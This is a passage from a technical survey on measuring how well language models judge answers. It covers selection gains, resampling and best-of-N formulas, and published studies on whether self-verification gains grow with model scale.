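Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this effect in common tests of confidence scores. They compared eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four models and four question-answering datasets, changing only how answers were labelled. Some labels came from ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap with a reference answer. The common F1 version of ROUGE-L tends to penalise long answers even when they are correct, because extra words lower the share of the answer that matches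 the reference. Many uncertainty scores also depend on length. For example, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer.

Answer length alone performed competitively with uncertainty scores when the labels were based on overlap, but ranked last when a language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. The ranking of the other methods also changed, so a researcher could have reached a different conclusion about which method was best by changing the labels.

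To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people label 450 answers. Cohen's kappa between the language model and each person was between 0.80 and 0.85, about the same as among the people. ROUGE-L with a widely used cut-off of 0.5 had a kappa of about zero. Its agreement depended strongly on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

The language model's labels are clearly better here, but they could share other biases with the scores. Santilli and colleagues suggest that style or vocabulary might affect both a model's stated confidence and another model's judgment of its answer. They recommend checking the labels against human judgments for each new task. Their results come from questions with a single correct answer, where such checks are relatively easy.

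### Correlating the writer's preferences with the judge's

The consistency test in *RankAlign*, by Rodriguez and colleagues, avoids subtracting scores on different scales. For each candidate answer, the researchers calculate two log-odds:

writer's log-odds = log[P(answer)/(1 − P(answer))]

judge's log-odds = log[P("Yes")/P("No")]

In one task, the writer's prompt is "A poodle is a kind of", and the judge's question is whether a poodle is a mammal. P(answer) is the probability of the first token of "mammal". The researchers compute the ordinary correlation between the two log-odds over all questions and candidates.

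For the small open model Gemma-2-2B, the correlation on this task was 0.76. The correlation can be high just because the model scores correct answers higher than wrong ones in both roles, even if the two sets of scores otherwise disagree. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation within each group, and found 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among wrong ones.

They then trained the model to rank answers as a judge in the same order as it did as a writer. This made the model more consistent, raising the correlation from 0.76 to 0.94, but slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as the judge's AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.935. Ordinary training on correct examples raised the correlation less, to 0.87, but increased AUROC to 0.983.

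On a second task, finding synonyms that fit a sentence, the same training raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.77 and the judge's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.870. However, the model's accuracy as a writer fell from 78% to 51%. The researchers counted the writer as accepting a candidate if the word was among its 100 most likely continuations.

The correlation can't replace AUROC, but a tester can compare the writer and the judge more fairly by computing one AUROC from the writer's log-odds and another from the judge's, using the same candidates. Both AUROCs have a chance level of 0.5 and a maximum of 1. The writer would still be at a disadvantage on correct but unusual answers, such as oganesson when the question asks for a noble gas.

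## Scoring a judge by the answers it selects

A tester can score a judge by having the model write several answers to each question, letting the judge choose one, and counting how often the chosen answer is correct. This score is in the same unit as generation accuracy. A judge that picks at random scores exactly *p*, the generation accuracy, and a perfect judge fails only when all the answers are wrong. AUROCs for the writer and the judge are also on the same scale as each other, but neither is a share of correct answers.

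### The best of two answers

Saunders and colleagues proposed this way of measuring the generator-discriminator gap. In their main tests, a model wrote two answers and estimated the probability that each contained a flaw. The researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate and compared its quality with that of an average answer.

They preferred this to accuracy partly because a yes-or-no judge needs a threshold that suits the share of good answers, and that share differed between models. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest. To choose between two answers, a judge only has to rank them correctly. The researchers also wanted to know whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones to the same question, which accuracy over many questions does not isolate.

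Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so the researchers also asked people which of two summaries was better. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting half. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the win rate follows from accuracy. The chosen answer wins if it is correct and the other is wrong, and loses in the opposite case. The share of wins minus the share of losses therefore equals the difference in accuracy, which gives

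win rate = (1 + ACC − ACC_G)/2

ACC is the accuracy of the chosen answers and ACC_G is generation accuracy. If ACC is 10 points higher than ACC_G, the win rate is 55%, so a judge can be useful even when its win rate is close to 50%.

The gain itself is easy to derive for a single question that the model answers correctly with probability *p*. Two independent answers are both correct with probability *p*², and one is correct and the other wrong with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The judge's choice matters only for these mixed pairs, where it picks the correct answer with probability *A*, its within-question AUROC. The accuracy of the chosen answer is therefore *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*A*, and subtracting *p* leaves

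gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*A* − 1)

With *A* at 0.8, the gain is 0.15 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.054 at *p* = 0.9. The judge is equally good in both cases, but only 18% of pairs are mixed at *p* = 0.9, compared with 50% at *p* = 0.5.

On a whole test, the gain depends on how success rates vary between questions. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions equals *p*(1 − *p*) calculated at the average success rate, minus the variance of the success rates. If a model is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on the rest, there are few mixed pairs and the gain nearly disappears. Throughout the table, the model answers half of the questions correctly on average.

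| Success rates on the questions | Gain from two answers, *A* = 0.8 | Perfect judge, two answers | Perfect judge, four answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% on every question | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.438 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| 95% on half, 5% on the other half | 0.0285 | 0.0475 | 0.093 |

The same judge gains five times as much in the top row as in the bottom one, but its gain divided by a perfect judge's gain is 0.6 in every row. This ratio is 2*A* − 1, the AUROC rescaled so that guessing scores 0. The gain alone measures how useful the judge is for this model on these questions, so a tester who wants to measure the judge's ability also needs the perfect judge's score.

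### What the first tests found

Saunders and colleagues trained each of their five models to write answers, judge them and criticise them. The tasks were summarisation, adding six-digit numbers, solving 3-SAT puzzles, putting words in alphabetical order and answering questions about a text from the RACE reading test. The judge consistently chose better answers than average, except where a model could not do the task at all. This exception follows from the formula, since a model that never answers correctly produces no mixed pairs.

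The summarisation result depends on people's ability to recognise good summaries, which was limited. In another part of the study, people found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when given model-written critiques.

The researchers also tested whether a model could explain the flaws it detected. The model criticised each of the two answers, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism won. This method selected worse answers than the model's direct verdicts on summarisation and 3-SAT, but better ones on addition and RACE. A person, or a program for the tasks with known answers, checked whether each criticism was valid, so the model could raise a doubtful objection and rely on the checker to dismiss it if it was wrong. Its direct verdicts had no such help, and the researchers suspect that this explains why criticism did better on some tasks. A selection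 score measures the whole procedure that picks the answer, including any step that uses ground truth.

### Resampling until the judge accepts

A judge that only says yes or no can still select answers if the model keeps writing until the judge accepts one, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. The judge accepts a share *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all answers. Of these, *pa*/*s* are correct, which is the judge's precision. Subtracting *p* gives

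gain = *pa*/*s* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *f*)/*s*

The numerator is the gain from selecting the best of two answers, because 2*A* − 1 equals *a* − *f* for yes-or-no verdicts. Dividing by *s* makes the gain larger, and the average number of attempts is 1/*s*. For the imaginary judge, with *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, the results are as follows:

| *p* | Accuracy after resampling | Gain | Average attempts | Raw gap |
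| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.953 | 0.053 | 1.2 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.192 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 2.0 | +0.46 |

Unlike the raw gap, the gain is positive at every success rate between 0 and 1 for any judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. It is zero for a judge that guesses. The gain still depends on *p*, and for this judge it peaks at 0.20 when *p* is 0.4. As *p* falls further, the gain shrinks because there are fewer correct answers to find, while the raw gap keeps rising.

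*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula by analysing how far a judge can shift a model's answers towards an ideal distribution. The remaining shortfall depends on Youden's *J*. This version also includes a limit on how far the submitted answers may depart from what the model usually writes, and it matches the formula above when that limit is loose. In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, resampling took about eight attempts on average with an imperfect judge and about six with a perfect one. The imperfect judge was therefore too strict, accepting about one answer in eight when about one in six was correct.

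Filtering one answer per question can raise the accuracy of accepted answers more than resampling, where the model keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer to every question. Suppose again that a model gets half of the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If the imaginary judge filters one answer per question, 69% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 19 points. Most of this gain comes from leaving hard questions unanswered, because the judge rejects 58% of the answers to hard questions and only 13% of those to easy ones. With resampling, accuracy rises only to 54%. A reported selection gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what happened to the questions without an accepted answer.

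### More samples and the judge's ceiling

In practice, the number of attempts has a limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the accuracy for up to *N* independent answers to one question when a question with no accepted answer counts as a failure. At least one answer passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, and an accepted answer is correct with probability *pa*/*s*, so

accuracy = (*pa*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

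Taking the first accepted answer gives the same result as generating all *N* and picking at random from those accepted, but it usually requires fewer answers. Iyengar estimates that, on programming problems from CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted answer matched the accuracy of a fixed number of attempts at 5% to 25% lower cost.

As *N* grows, accuracy approaches the judge's precision. The table compares the imaginary judge with the stricter one from the discussion of costs, which accepts 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Both have a *J* of 0.5, and the model answers the question correctly half the time. In the "fallback" columns, the model submits a random rejected answer if the judge accepts none. Mukherjee and colleagues use this rule when they generate answers in batches.

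| Answers | Imaginary judge, none accepted = failure | Stricter judge, none accepted = failure | Imaginary judge, fallback | Stricter judge, fallback | Perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.495 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.682 | 0.704 | 0.684 | 0.759 | 0.938 |
| Unlimited | 0.692 | 0.857 | 0.692 | 0.857 | 1.000 |

With two answers and a fallback, the judges are equally good, as the best-of-two formula implies. If a question without an accepted answer counts as a failure, the imaginary judge is better with up to three answers and the stricter judge is better with four or more. The ceiling depends on *f*/*a*, the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers divided by the rate at which it accepts correct ones. That ratio is 0.44 for the imaginary judge and 0.17 for the stricter one. Balanced accuracy cannot identify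 the better judge here, because which judge is better depends on the number of answers and the fallback rule.

The first row also shows how a judge can appear to do harm. With a single attempt and no fallback, every correct answer the judge rejects is lost. Iyengar finds this in data from an agent that repairs faults in real software. A language model checked each proposed repair, and only repairs it rated above 0.5 counted. With one attempt per fault, this check lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, which implies it rejected about 23% of the correct repairs. A tester could easily mistake this for a judge that is worse than guessing. The best threshold policy was no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more. With at least two attempts, submitting the highest-rated repair, whatever its rating, worked better than any threshold.

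Asking more judges does not necessarily raise the ceiling on the accuracy of the selected answers. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) and more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), and the accuracy of the selected answers barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the same mistake. On graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and 4.8 points with 64.

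### When the highest score wins

With graded scores, the judge can always submit the answer it scores highest, so no question goes unanswered. With two answers per question, the result depends only on *p* and the within-question AUROC. With more answers, it depends increasingly on the very highest scores, where AUROC is a poor guide to the judge's performance.

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly except that 5% of wrong answers exploit a weakness and get the top score. Its AUROC is 0.95. If half of the model's answers are correct, the answer the judge selects is correct 73% of the time with two answers to choose from and 86% with five. With 64 answers, at least one will probably exploit the weakness, and accuracy falls to 20%, far below the 50% expected from picking at random. Iyengar proves that, as the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those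 with the highest scores, which is zero in this example.

Real judges can also be good selectors on one test and poor ones on another. Iyengar examined a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues that combines many weak judges into one score. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% for selection by yes-or-no verdicts. On GPQA, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection by a single yes-or-no verdict per answer. When Saunders and colleagues selected answers by the seriousness of the criticism, the best of eight may have been worse than the best of four, but the results were noisy.

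A judge that sees several answers at once can gain accuracy without judging any of them, by choosing the most common one. If a model is right half of the time and its wrong answers never coincide, this kind of vote among four answers is correct 75% of the time. With two answers, a vote does no better than a random pick because the answers either agree or tie, which is a further advantage of the best-of-two test. With more samples, the tester should compare the judge with a majority vote as well as with a random pick.

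In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that examines all of a model's answers together and is deliberately given the share that agree with each one. They report that it improved best-of-64 accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6% over strong alternatives. To measure how much comparing answers contributes, they also trained a version that sees only one answer at a time. This is a sensible control because the full judge's gain could come from assessing the answers, counting them or both.

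Majority voting also has a limit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote never got much above 43%, according to Iyengar. The model's average success rate on a single attempt was 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

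### Choosing among four of one's own answers

In one of the broadest early tests of this kind, Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on four tasks, with four answers to each question. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench responses out of 10.

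In the 55 published comparisons, a model's own choice scored higher than a random pick 28 times, lower 25 times and the same twice. The table shows some of these results, and its last column gives the most that a perfect judge could have added, (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁴. That figure assumes every question is equally hard, so the true limit is lower. The paper does not report a perfect judge's score.

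| Model and task | Random pick | Own choice | Difference | Most a perfect judge could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, mathematics | 93.6% | 94.3% | +0.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo, trivia | 79.9% | 80.1% | +0.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, trivia | 67.1% | 69.2% | +2.1 | 31.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, trivia | 53.2% | 56.4% | +3.2 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat, mathematics | 42.5% | 36.6% | −5.9 | 46.6 |

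GPT-4-turbo's gain in mathematics is only about nine questions out of 1,319. It could easily be due to chance, but it is also consistent with fairly good judgment. Suppose the model always solves 92% of the problems, never solves 5%, and solves the remaining 3% half of the time. Its generation accuracy is then 93.5%, and a perfect judge choosing among four answers would add only 1.3 points. The 0.7-point gain would be about half of what was possible. The published averages are consistent with both this case and one in which the judge missed most of its opportunities.

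The chat version of LLaMA-2 70B, by contrast, made worse choices than random, so a lack of opportunities cannot explain its result. Its score stayed below that of a random pick when Jiang and colleagues gave it more worked examples. Asking it to score each answer separately also made little difference.

The response format was part of the problem for some models, because an invalid choice counted as picking the worst answer. LLaMA-2 7B made an invalid choice on 26% of trivia questions. If those failures were unrelated to question difficulty, the scoring rule explains at most 9 points of the model's 17-point drop. LLaMA-2 70B made an invalid choice on 13% of the mathematics questions and still gained 2.2 points. Under the same assumption, replacing its invalid choices with random picks could have added up to 5 more points.

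The paper is also inconsistent about statistical significance. The researchers tested the hypothesis that a model's own choices are no better than random picks, so a small p-value is evidence that the model can select better than chance. The main text reports p-values above 0.05 in 54 of 56 experiments, while a table caption reports them as below 0.05 in the same 54. The main text has the direction right, but there were only 55 experiments because GPT-4-turbo had no MT-Bench result. The researchers printed 29 p-values, mostly omitting them where the model's choices did no better than random picks. Two of the 29 are below 0.05, both on trivia, for LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

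Even those p-values look doubtful. LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points on trivia, with a printed p-value of 0.07. On the stated 17,944 questions, that is a net gain of about 250 correct answers. The researchers say they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that only the model's choice got right with the number that only the random pick got right. A gain of that size would give a p-value of at most about 0.03, reached only if exactly one of the two picks was right on every question. The researchers may have tested fewer questions or used a different calculation. Some of the small trivia gains could be more reliable than the paper suggests.

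A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that a model cannot judge, because it can also result from too few questions, or from too few with both correct and wrong answers. The same test detected larger gains in two models trained partly by filling in missing passages of text. On trivia, Flan-T5 XXL improved from 28.7% to 34.5% and Flan-UL2 from 52.7% to 56.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain this, but note that the models' training data differed too. In their experiment with easier wrong answers, models that gained little or nothing on their own answers could still reject some kinds of error.

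A tester can use the same samples to check whether a judge lacked the opportunity to pick better answers or the ability to do so. The share of questions with at least one correct answer is the score a perfect judge would get, and the average accuracy of all four answers is a less noisy baseline than the accuracy of one drawn at random. The tester can then compare the judge's choices with random picks on only the questions that have both correct and wrong answers. If the judge does no better than random on a large number of these questions, and the invalid responses don't explain the result, that is evidence that the judge cannot tell that model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

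## Whether the gap grows as models improve

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between judging and answering grows as models improve. Song and colleagues report that one version of the gap rises steadily with the computation used to train a model. Lu and colleagues find that the strongest model families they tested gain almost nothing from judging their own answers. Some of this disagreement would appear even if every model judged equally well, because a selection gain depends on the generator's accuracy as well as on the judge.

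### One judge and two generators

Suppose the imaginary judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, assesses answers from a weak generator that is right 30% of the time and a strong one that is right 90% of the time.

| Measure | Weak generator (*p* = 0.3) | Strong generator (*p* = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gap | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Gain from resampling | 0.19 | 0.05 |
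| Share of errors removed | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Youden's *J* | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge is the same in both columns, but the gap shrinks by the first two measures, grows by the third and stays constant by the fourth.

The share of errors removed is the gain from resampling divided by the generator's error rate, 1 − *p*. If *s* is the share of answers the judge accepts, the gain is *p*(1 − *p*)*J*/*s*, so

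share of errors removed = *pJ*/*s* = *pJ*/(*f* + *pJ*)

This measure is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a judge that never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the generator's accuracy. For any judge between these extremes, it rises with *p*. For the imaginary judge, it goes from near 0 when the generator is almost always wrong to near *J*/*a*, or 0.56, when the generator is almost always right.

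The measure can rise while the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the strong generator's errors are subtler and the judge accepts 60% of them, *J* falls from 0.50 to 0.30, but the judge cuts the strong generator's error rate by 31%, compared with 27% for the weak one.

### A relative gap that rises with training

Song and colleagues report the selection gain as an absolute gap, which is the gain itself, and a relative gap, which is the average share of errors removed per question. They calculate the relative gap by dividing the gain on each question by the model's error rate on that question, then averaging over the questions.

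Because of the averaging, the absolute and relative gaps can have opposite signs. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time and filtering lowers this to 90%, the absolute gap on that question is −5 points but the relative gap is −100%. A few such questions can outweigh many small improvements. With one of the paper's thresholds, Qwen-1.5 7B had an absolute gap of +0.70 points and a relative gap of −0.35%.

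The researchers tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In one method, the model's score for an answer was the probability it gave to the word "Correct". In another, it reasoned briefly and then gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. The main tests were the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

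With the 1-to-10 scores, the relative gap rose with pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the first stage of training. The researchers conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. The probability of "Correct" was a less reliable measure. With one threshold, it gave relative gaps of +15.8% for Qwen-1.5 7B, −15.5% for the 14B model and +18.7% for the 72B model.

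They also say that small models cannot improve by judging themselves, and name three models whose gaps they describe as zero or negative with nearly all methods. Their results support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. But Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had positive gaps in seven of eight variants, though most of Llama-2 7B's were under one point.

The pattern also depended on the task. On 3,610 factual questions, the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models rose with size from 6.5% to 41.5%, but the gap stayed below one point. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% on average, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models solved about 2% or less and gained nothing. Checking a filled-in sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but a model still has to be able to do the check.

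### Separating the judge from the accuracy

The published figures for GSM8K make it possible to estimate how much of the rise in the relative gap came from better judging. The paper does not report *a* and *f*, so *J* is out of reach, but their ratio is not. If *q* is the accuracy of the accepted answers,

*a*/*f* = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

This ratio is the judge's rate of accepting correct answers divided by its rate of accepting wrong ones. It is 2.25 for the imaginary judge with either generator, and 1 for a judge that guesses. The table applies the formula to the Qwen-1.5 models, which accepted any of their own answers that they scored 8 or higher.

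| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Estimated *a*/*f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% | 1.00 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% | 1.04 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% | 1.09 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% | 1.08 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% | 1.08 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% | 1.09 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% | 1.14 |

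Judging improved between the smallest model and the 4B model, and again between 32B and 72B. Between 4B and 32B, the relative gap rose from 6.9% to 8.4% while the estimated ratio stayed flat, so higher accuracy can explain that part of the rise. The relative gap did dip at 7B.

The estimates are too low because they treat all questions as equally hard. If the imaginary judge assesses a model that gets half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the formula gives 1.18 instead of 2.25. The ratios in the table are therefore not evidence that these judges were nearly useless, and small differences between the ratios could come from the spread of question difficulty. A second estimate is less sensitive to that spread. The relative gain on each question is *pJ*/*s*, so dividing the average relative gap by the accuracy gives a rough estimate of *J*/*s*. This follows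 the same pattern, at 0.14 for 4B, 0.12 for 32B and 0.20 for 72B.

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers, which is close to a real version of the two-generator example. The next table shows the gains when Qwen-2 72B judged answers from four generators on GSM8K, again scoring them from 1 to 10. Here the share of errors removed is the total gain divided by the overall error rate.

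| Generator | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Estimated *a*/*f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 21.6 | 29% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 15.1 | 30% | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 5.3 | 22% | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.3 | 12% | 1.2 |

The share of errors removed decreases down the table, whereas it would increase if the judge's rates were fixed. The estimated ratio also decreases. This suggests that the same judge found the stronger generators' errors harder to spot. Some of the decrease could reflect a different spread of difficulty, but *Variation in Verification* measured rejection rates directly and found that judges miss more errors from stronger generators.

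Larger models were nevertheless better judges of the same answers. On answers from Qwen-2 7B, the selection gain was −1.4 points with the 0.5B judge and +5.3 points with the 72B judge. When each Qwen-2 model judged itself, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the estimated ratio rose only from 1.03 for the smallest model to 1.17 for the largest. The relative gap rose from 1.6% to 14.3%.

When the researchers repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted, accuracy rose, but the absolute gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. The share of questions for which at least one of many answers was correct also fell, possibly because the models had settled on wrong answers that they accepted. This share did not fall when the researchers used true labels instead of the models' judgments.

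### Strong models that gain little from judging themselves

Lu and colleagues' study, which the conference ICLR lists as *Beyond Solving*, tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Three benchmarks were synthetic (3-SAT, sudoku and matrix multiplication), and the others covered mathematics, common sense, science and social science. The main comparison used 21 models with further training after the base stage, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families.

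One experiment tested whether "verifier gain" (precision minus generation accuracy) predicts real improvements by resampling answers with 144 pairs of generator and judge, keeping the tenth answer if the judge had accepted none. The measured and predicted gains correlated more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This is good evidence that verifier gain ranks pairs correctly, but weaker evidence that it predicts the size of the gain, since a measure that doubled every gain would correlate just as well.

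Models that answered more questions correctly also judged answers more accurately. When models judge their own answers, this can happen even if they are equally good at judging. The imaginary judge's accuracy, for example, rises from 69% to 87% between the two generators. The result is more informative for answers from other model families, because the judges were then assessing answers from largely the same generators.

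The difference is clearer in the false positive rate. As models became better at answering, they accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Gains from judging were smallest when models judged their own answers, and did not increase with the model's accuracy. They were largest for answers from other families, which stronger models judged better.

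The researchers also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 before and after the later training, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Accuracy at answering rose by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. False positives on the models' own answers increased and self-judging gains fell, while gains on other families' answers rose. A higher *p* alone can lower the gain. If a generator's accuracy rose from 40% to 75%, the imaginary judge's gain would fall from 20 to 12 points. But a change in the share of wrong answers cannot raise the false positive rate, so either the remaining errors were harder to spot or the models had become more lenient towards their own answers.

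Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering, so a separate check adds little. At least one phrase such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families with minimal gains from judging their own answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across four families that differ in many other ways. A word like "wait" also doesn't show that the model found or corrected an error. A better test would be to have the same model answer with and without extended reasoning, then have one fixed judge assess both sets of answers. If the explanation is right, the judge should gain less on the answers written with reasoning, even at the same generation accuracy.

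Similarity between models is another possible explanation. The researchers converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to measure how similar two models' solutions were. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. A model is most similar to itself, so it may repeat its mistakes when it judges its own answers, whether or not it checked its work while answering.

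### Where the two studies disagree

Lu and colleagues note that their results seem to contradict those of Song and colleagues, and point out that the earlier study used older models. The studies also differ in several other ways.

| | Song and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models in the main comparison | Base models | Models with further training |
| Tasks behind the main result | Two mathematics benchmarks | Average over nine benchmarks |
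| Maximum length of an answer | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| How the judge's choices count | Filtering among 128 answers to each question | Precision over all questions in a benchmark |
| Trend when models judge themselves | Relative gap rises, absolute gap has no clear trend | Absolute gain does not rise with accuracy |
| Trend when they judge others | Gain rises with the judge's size | Stronger models gain more on other families' answers |

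The results of Song and colleagues and Lu and colleagues appear to contradict each other mostly because one is a relative gap and the other is an absolute gain. Neither study found that absolute gains from self-judging grow as models improve, and both found that stronger models are better at judging other models' answers. Song and colleagues could therefore be right that the share of errors removed rises with scale, and Lu and colleagues could also be right that a stronger model does not gain more points from judging itself.

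Precision over a whole benchmark should make gains look larger, because a judge can also raise it by rejecting answers to hard questions. The choice of measure therefore does not explain why the gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek were so close to zero. Further training is a more likely cause. In an appendix, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap did not rise consistently with compute for the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5. It did for Llama-2's chat models, but there were only three of them.

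The tasks probably also contributed. Four or five of the nine benchmarks rely heavily on knowledge, and Song and colleagues also found little or no gain on such tasks. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, 3-SAT and sudoku, so the average gain over all nine should be smaller than the gain on mathematics alone. Lu and colleagues also discarded answers without a clearly marked final result. If a reasoning model ran out of space mainly on hard problems, discarding those answers would have raised the share of correct answers in its pool and left less to gain.

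The same estimate of *a*/*f* isn't possible for the later study because Lu and colleagues plot their judges' results without printing the values. But they calculated both rates for every pair, so a table of *J* by generator and judge would show how much of the missing gain came from high accuracy and how much from errors that the judge accepted.

### Evidence from newer studies

Direct replications with the largest current models are hard to find, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the question. The first part is whether a judge could still improve strong models' results by choosing among their attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compares single attempts with five attempts on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on computer tasks. A perfect judge choosing among five attempts would add 13.0 points for OpenAI's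 GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. There is still considerable room for improvement on hard tasks, but these figures do not measure how much of it the models could achieve by judging their own attempts.

In the researchers' own experiments, two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, chose among 128 of their own answers to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. The researchers' best method scores random groups of four answers together and averages the scores over several rounds. The answers chosen this way were still 14.3 points less accurate on average than a perfect judge's choices. With an earlier method based on pairwise comparisons, this shortfall grew with the number of answers, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that it shrank with more answers when they combined many weak judges.

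Buvanesh and colleagues also explain why more judging does not close the shortfall. They measure how often a judge scores a wrong answer at least as high as a correct one to the same question. If this happens with probability *m* for a particular pair, the error splits into two parts:

*m* = *m*² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which is largest when the judge's preference changes from one attempt to the next. Averaging many scores makes the preference more consistent, whether or not it is right. Suppose a judge misranks three pairs 20% of the time and a fourth 80% of the time, for an average error of 35%. If averaging makes it always follow its usual preference, it ranks the first three correctly and the fourth wrongly, so the error falls only to 25%. In the experiments, variance generally fell with more computation while bias levelled off.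 The researchers estimate by extrapolation that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error.

*J* may not stay constant as generators improve. Iyengar finds on three programming benchmarks that false positive rates rise with the generator's ability. For verifiers that give graded scores, he attributes this to the threshold, because a cut-off that suits a weak generator may be too lenient for a strong one. If so, a tester could recover some of the lost *J* by setting a new threshold for each generator, unless the wrong answers score as high as the correct ones.

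Filtering with a judge can make two generators look much more alike in accuracy, because the weaker one has more errors to remove and its errors are often easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, filtering with GPT-4o as the judge shrank the accuracy difference between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B by 75.7%. In the two-generator example, the imaginary judge narrows the difference by 23%, from 60 to 46 points.

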